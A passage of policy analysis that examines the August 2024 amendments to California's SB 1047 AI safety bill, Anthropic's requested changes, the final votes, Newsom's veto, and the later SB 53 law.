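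Calvin attributed the change to stakeholders' worries about "excessive institutional overhead". The state would have avoided setting up a new division, but it would still have had to write two sets of regulations and one set of guidance every year, with a nine-member board to review them. The amendments also removed the division's fees, so the agency would presumably have needed money from the ordinary budget for work that developers were originally supposed to fund.

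### Reasonable assurance and reasonable care

Under the July text, a developer's safety protocol had to provide reasonable assurance that the developer's model would not pose an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In the final text, the protocol had to set out protections that would satisfy the developer's duty "to take reasonable care to avoid producing" a model that posed such a risk. Developers also had to take reasonable care in testing their models and in choosing safeguards before release.

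The bill listed four things for courts to consider in deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care:

- the quality of its protocol
- how faithfully it followed the protocol
- how the protocol compared with those of developers of similarly powerful models
- how rigorously it investigated and managed the risks

All four factors were "relevant but not conclusive". Wiener's press release also mentioned whether a developer had consulted NIST's standards, but the final text makes considering NIST's guidance a duty separate from the four factors.

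Wiener and Calvin presented the new standard as a clarification. Reasonable care is the usual test in negligence cases, so judges and companies' lawyers have many past decisions to draw on. "Reasonable assurance" had no comparable history in that area of law, and a developer could have worried that a court would treat it as close to a guarantee. The bill's June definition should have limited that worry, but it didn't specify how much less than certainty would be enough.

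The argument that reasonable care was the weaker standard starts from its focus on the developer's conduct. Reasonable assurance concerns how confident the developer can be that its model is safe. Under reasonable care, a developer could do everything a careful company would do, remain quite unsure whether its model was dangerous, and still meet the standard. Comparing protocols across the industry could also help a careless developer if its competitors were equally careless. The developer could raise that defense, but courts could reject it, because in negligence law a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care.

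The change probably weakened the duty a little, but less than the wording suggests. The final text still prohibited a developer from releasing a covered model if there was "an unreasonable risk" that it would cause or materially enable critical harm, with no exception for developers who had been careful. A company seriously unsure about its model would have had to consider this rule as well as its duty of care.

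Anthropic mostly got what it wanted. It had asked for the first factor, the quality of the protocol. But it wanted the question to arise after a catastrophe, while the bill imposed the duty starting before training.

### Perjury and penalties before harm

The final text also replaced the sworn certification with an unsworn "statement of compliance". It limited the main fine to violations that caused death, bodily harm, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent risk or threat to public safety.

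Suppose a developer spends $200 million on computing power to train a model. In its protocol, the developer commits to testing the model before release to see whether it can help with biological weapons. The company is running late, so it skips the tests and releases the model, which harms nobody. Its chief technology officer then tells the state in a signed document that the tests were completed.

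Under the July text, the Attorney General could have sought a fine of up to 10 percent of the computing cost, or $20 million, for a first violation. The officer could also have faced prosecution for perjury, a felony in California, for knowingly lying in a sworn certification.

Under the final text, the $20 million fine is available only if skipping the tests created an imminent risk or threat to public safety. That would be hard to show if the model later turned out to be harmless. The Attorney General could still ask a court to order the developer to run the tests or stop offering the model, and could recover legal costs. The developer would also need an annual outside audit, and the auditor would have to report any violations it found, so the lie might well become known.

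The consequences for the officer are less clear. Wiener's press release described the change as replacing criminal penalties with civil ones, but the final text contains no separate fine for a developer's false compliance statement. It prohibits false or materially misleading statements about a protocol only where they already violate another state law, such as the law on unfair competition. Calvin's overview also pointed to existing law on submitting false documents to public agencies. California makes it a crime to knowingly file certain false documents with a public office, so the officer might still have faced criminal liability. A prosecutor would first have had to persuade a court that the law covered this kind of statement.

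The bill treated auditors more strictly than developers. The Attorney General could seek a fine against an auditor who knowingly misrepresented something important in a report, even if no one was harmed. If the auditor in this example had helped hide the missing tests, the bill would have provided a fine for the auditor's lie but not for the developer's.

The amended bill dropped criminal penalties, as Anthropic had asked. Anthropic's July proposal would also have let the state act, before any harm occurred, against a developer that ignored its own protocol or made materially false statements about it. The amended bill allowed this but removed the fine in such cases, which went further than Anthropic had asked. It also still let the Attorney General seek a court order over any violation of the bill, which was broader than Anthropic wanted.

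### Publication, audits and fine-tuning

The amendments required developers to publish redacted safety protocols and audit reports and send the redacted versions to the Attorney General, who could ask for the originals. Previously, the bill had required developers to send the full documents to the division. Developers could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. These changes were very close to what Anthropic had requested. Outsiders would have been able to read the protocols for the first time, but the state would no longer have received the full versions automatically.

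The audit rules became stricter, which Anthropic had not requested. The final text replaced the division's guidance for auditors with binding regulations, which the Government Operations Agency was to issue by January 2027. It also required audits starting in January 2026, two years earlier than the July text, so the first audits could have taken place before the state had any rules for them.

Another change made it harder for developers to avoid responsibility. The bill already excluded harms caused by information publicly available elsewhere. The final text limited this exclusion to information reasonably accessible to "an ordinary person". According to Calvin, the exclusion would therefore not cover a biological weapon that a model pieced together from obscure virology papers, even if an expert could have found the papers.

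The most important change for start-ups and open-source developers was a $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. A company that fine-tuned a model using at least 3 × 10^25 operations would be responsible for the fine-tuned model only if it also spent more than $10 million on computing power. The agency could change the number of operations but not the dollar amount, which would rise only with inflation.

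The new minimum cost might not have made much difference at first. If 10^26 operations cost $100 million, then 3 × 10^25 would cost $30 million, well above the minimum. It would have mattered more as computing became cheaper, or if the agency lowered the required number of operations.

The drafting also seems to have left a gap. The original developer still had duties over "covered model derivatives", but the final definition included a fine-tuned copy only if the fine-tuning cost more than $10 million. Under a literal reading, a copy fine-tuned for a few hundred dollars to remove its safeguards was neither a covered model nor a derivative. The Privacy Committee's staff had worried about this kind of cheap modification. The original developer still had to describe in its protocol how it tested for the risks of later modifications, so it could not have ignored them completely.

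The August amendments assigned CalCompute to a 14-member consortium in the Government Operations Agency, which would design the cluster and estimate its cost. The earlier bill had the Department of Technology hire consultants to create it. The consortium was to try to place the cluster within the University of California. As before, work would not begin until the Legislature funded it. Anthropic had made no request about CalCompute, and the change to it is one of the few in August that look like ordinary cost-cutting.

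Anthropic's remaining requests had mixed results:

| Subject | July text | Final text | Anthropic's request |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contents of the protocol | Specific tests set out before training | Testing procedure set out before training, specific tests recorded before release; nine required elements | Partly met |
| Prices | Uniform prices for computing power and model access | No such rule | Met |
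| Cloud customers | Checks on customers who could train a covered model | Checks kept | Refused |
| Court orders | Shutdown and deletion named as remedies | Neither named, but no limit to the model involved in a harm | Partly met |
| Critical harm | Developer's causal role less explicit | Model must cause or materially enable the harm; no general military exclusion | Partly met |
| Whistleblowers | Contractors needed their own reporting systems | Contractors could use the developer's system, but their workers kept their protection | Mostly refused |

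### The final votes and the veto

On 21 August Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote to Governor Newsom that the amended bill was roughly halfway between the original and the version Anthropic had proposed. Amodei thought its benefits now "likely outweigh its costs" but wasn't certain, and he didn't directly ask Newsom to sign it. Anthropic still worried that the agency's guidance and the Attorney General's power to seek court orders could lead to overreach.

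Other critics were less satisfied. OpenAI opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener the same day, arguing that the federal government should regulate the risks of frontier AI. Nancy Pelosi, the former US House Speaker, had announced her opposition the day after the committee vote. Microsoft told KQED that it had no position on the bill but preferred federal legislation.

The Assembly passed SB 1047 by 48–16 on 28 August, with Wicks voting in favor, and the Senate accepted the Assembly's changes by 30–9 the next day. *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Passes Assembly*, a press release from Senator Scott Wiener's office, gives the Assembly vote as 49–15, and the office's *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor* gives the Senate vote as 29–9. The counts probably differ because legislators can add or change votes after the initial count if the outcome stays the same.

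Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September, citing concerns about which models it covered (Foley & Lardner, 2024). He argued in his veto message that regulating only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialized models might prove just as dangerous. He also objected that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data. The August amendments had done little to address either objection. They kept the computing and cost thresholds for newly trained models, which Anthropic hadn't asked Wiener to abandon.

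### What SB 53 brought back

The next year, Wiener introduced SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act. Newsom signed it on 29 September 2025, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

SB 53 revived SB 1047's disclosure requirements. Large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it, and developers must report serious safety incidents to the state. The law also protects whistleblowers, though it covers a narrower group of workers than SB 1047 did and leaves out contractors, as Anthropic had wanted in 2024. It sets up another consortium to plan CalCompute, which again depends on funding.

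Most of SB 1047's disputed provisions did not return in SB 53. The newer law has no Frontier Model Division or Board of Frontier Models, no penalty of perjury, and no general duty to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm. It also leaves out mandatory outside audits, the shutdown requirement, and the checks on cloud customers. The California Department of Technology reviews the law's definitions and recommends changes to the Legislature, whereas SB 1047 would have let a state agency change the computing thresholds itself.

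The state did regain the power to fine developers before any harm occurs. A large developer that skipped the tests promised in its framework and lied about it would now commit two violations, and the Attorney General could seek up to $1 million for each. That is far less than the $20 million possible under the July 2024 text, but the final version of SB 1047 would itself have allowed a fine only if the missing tests had put the public in imminent danger.
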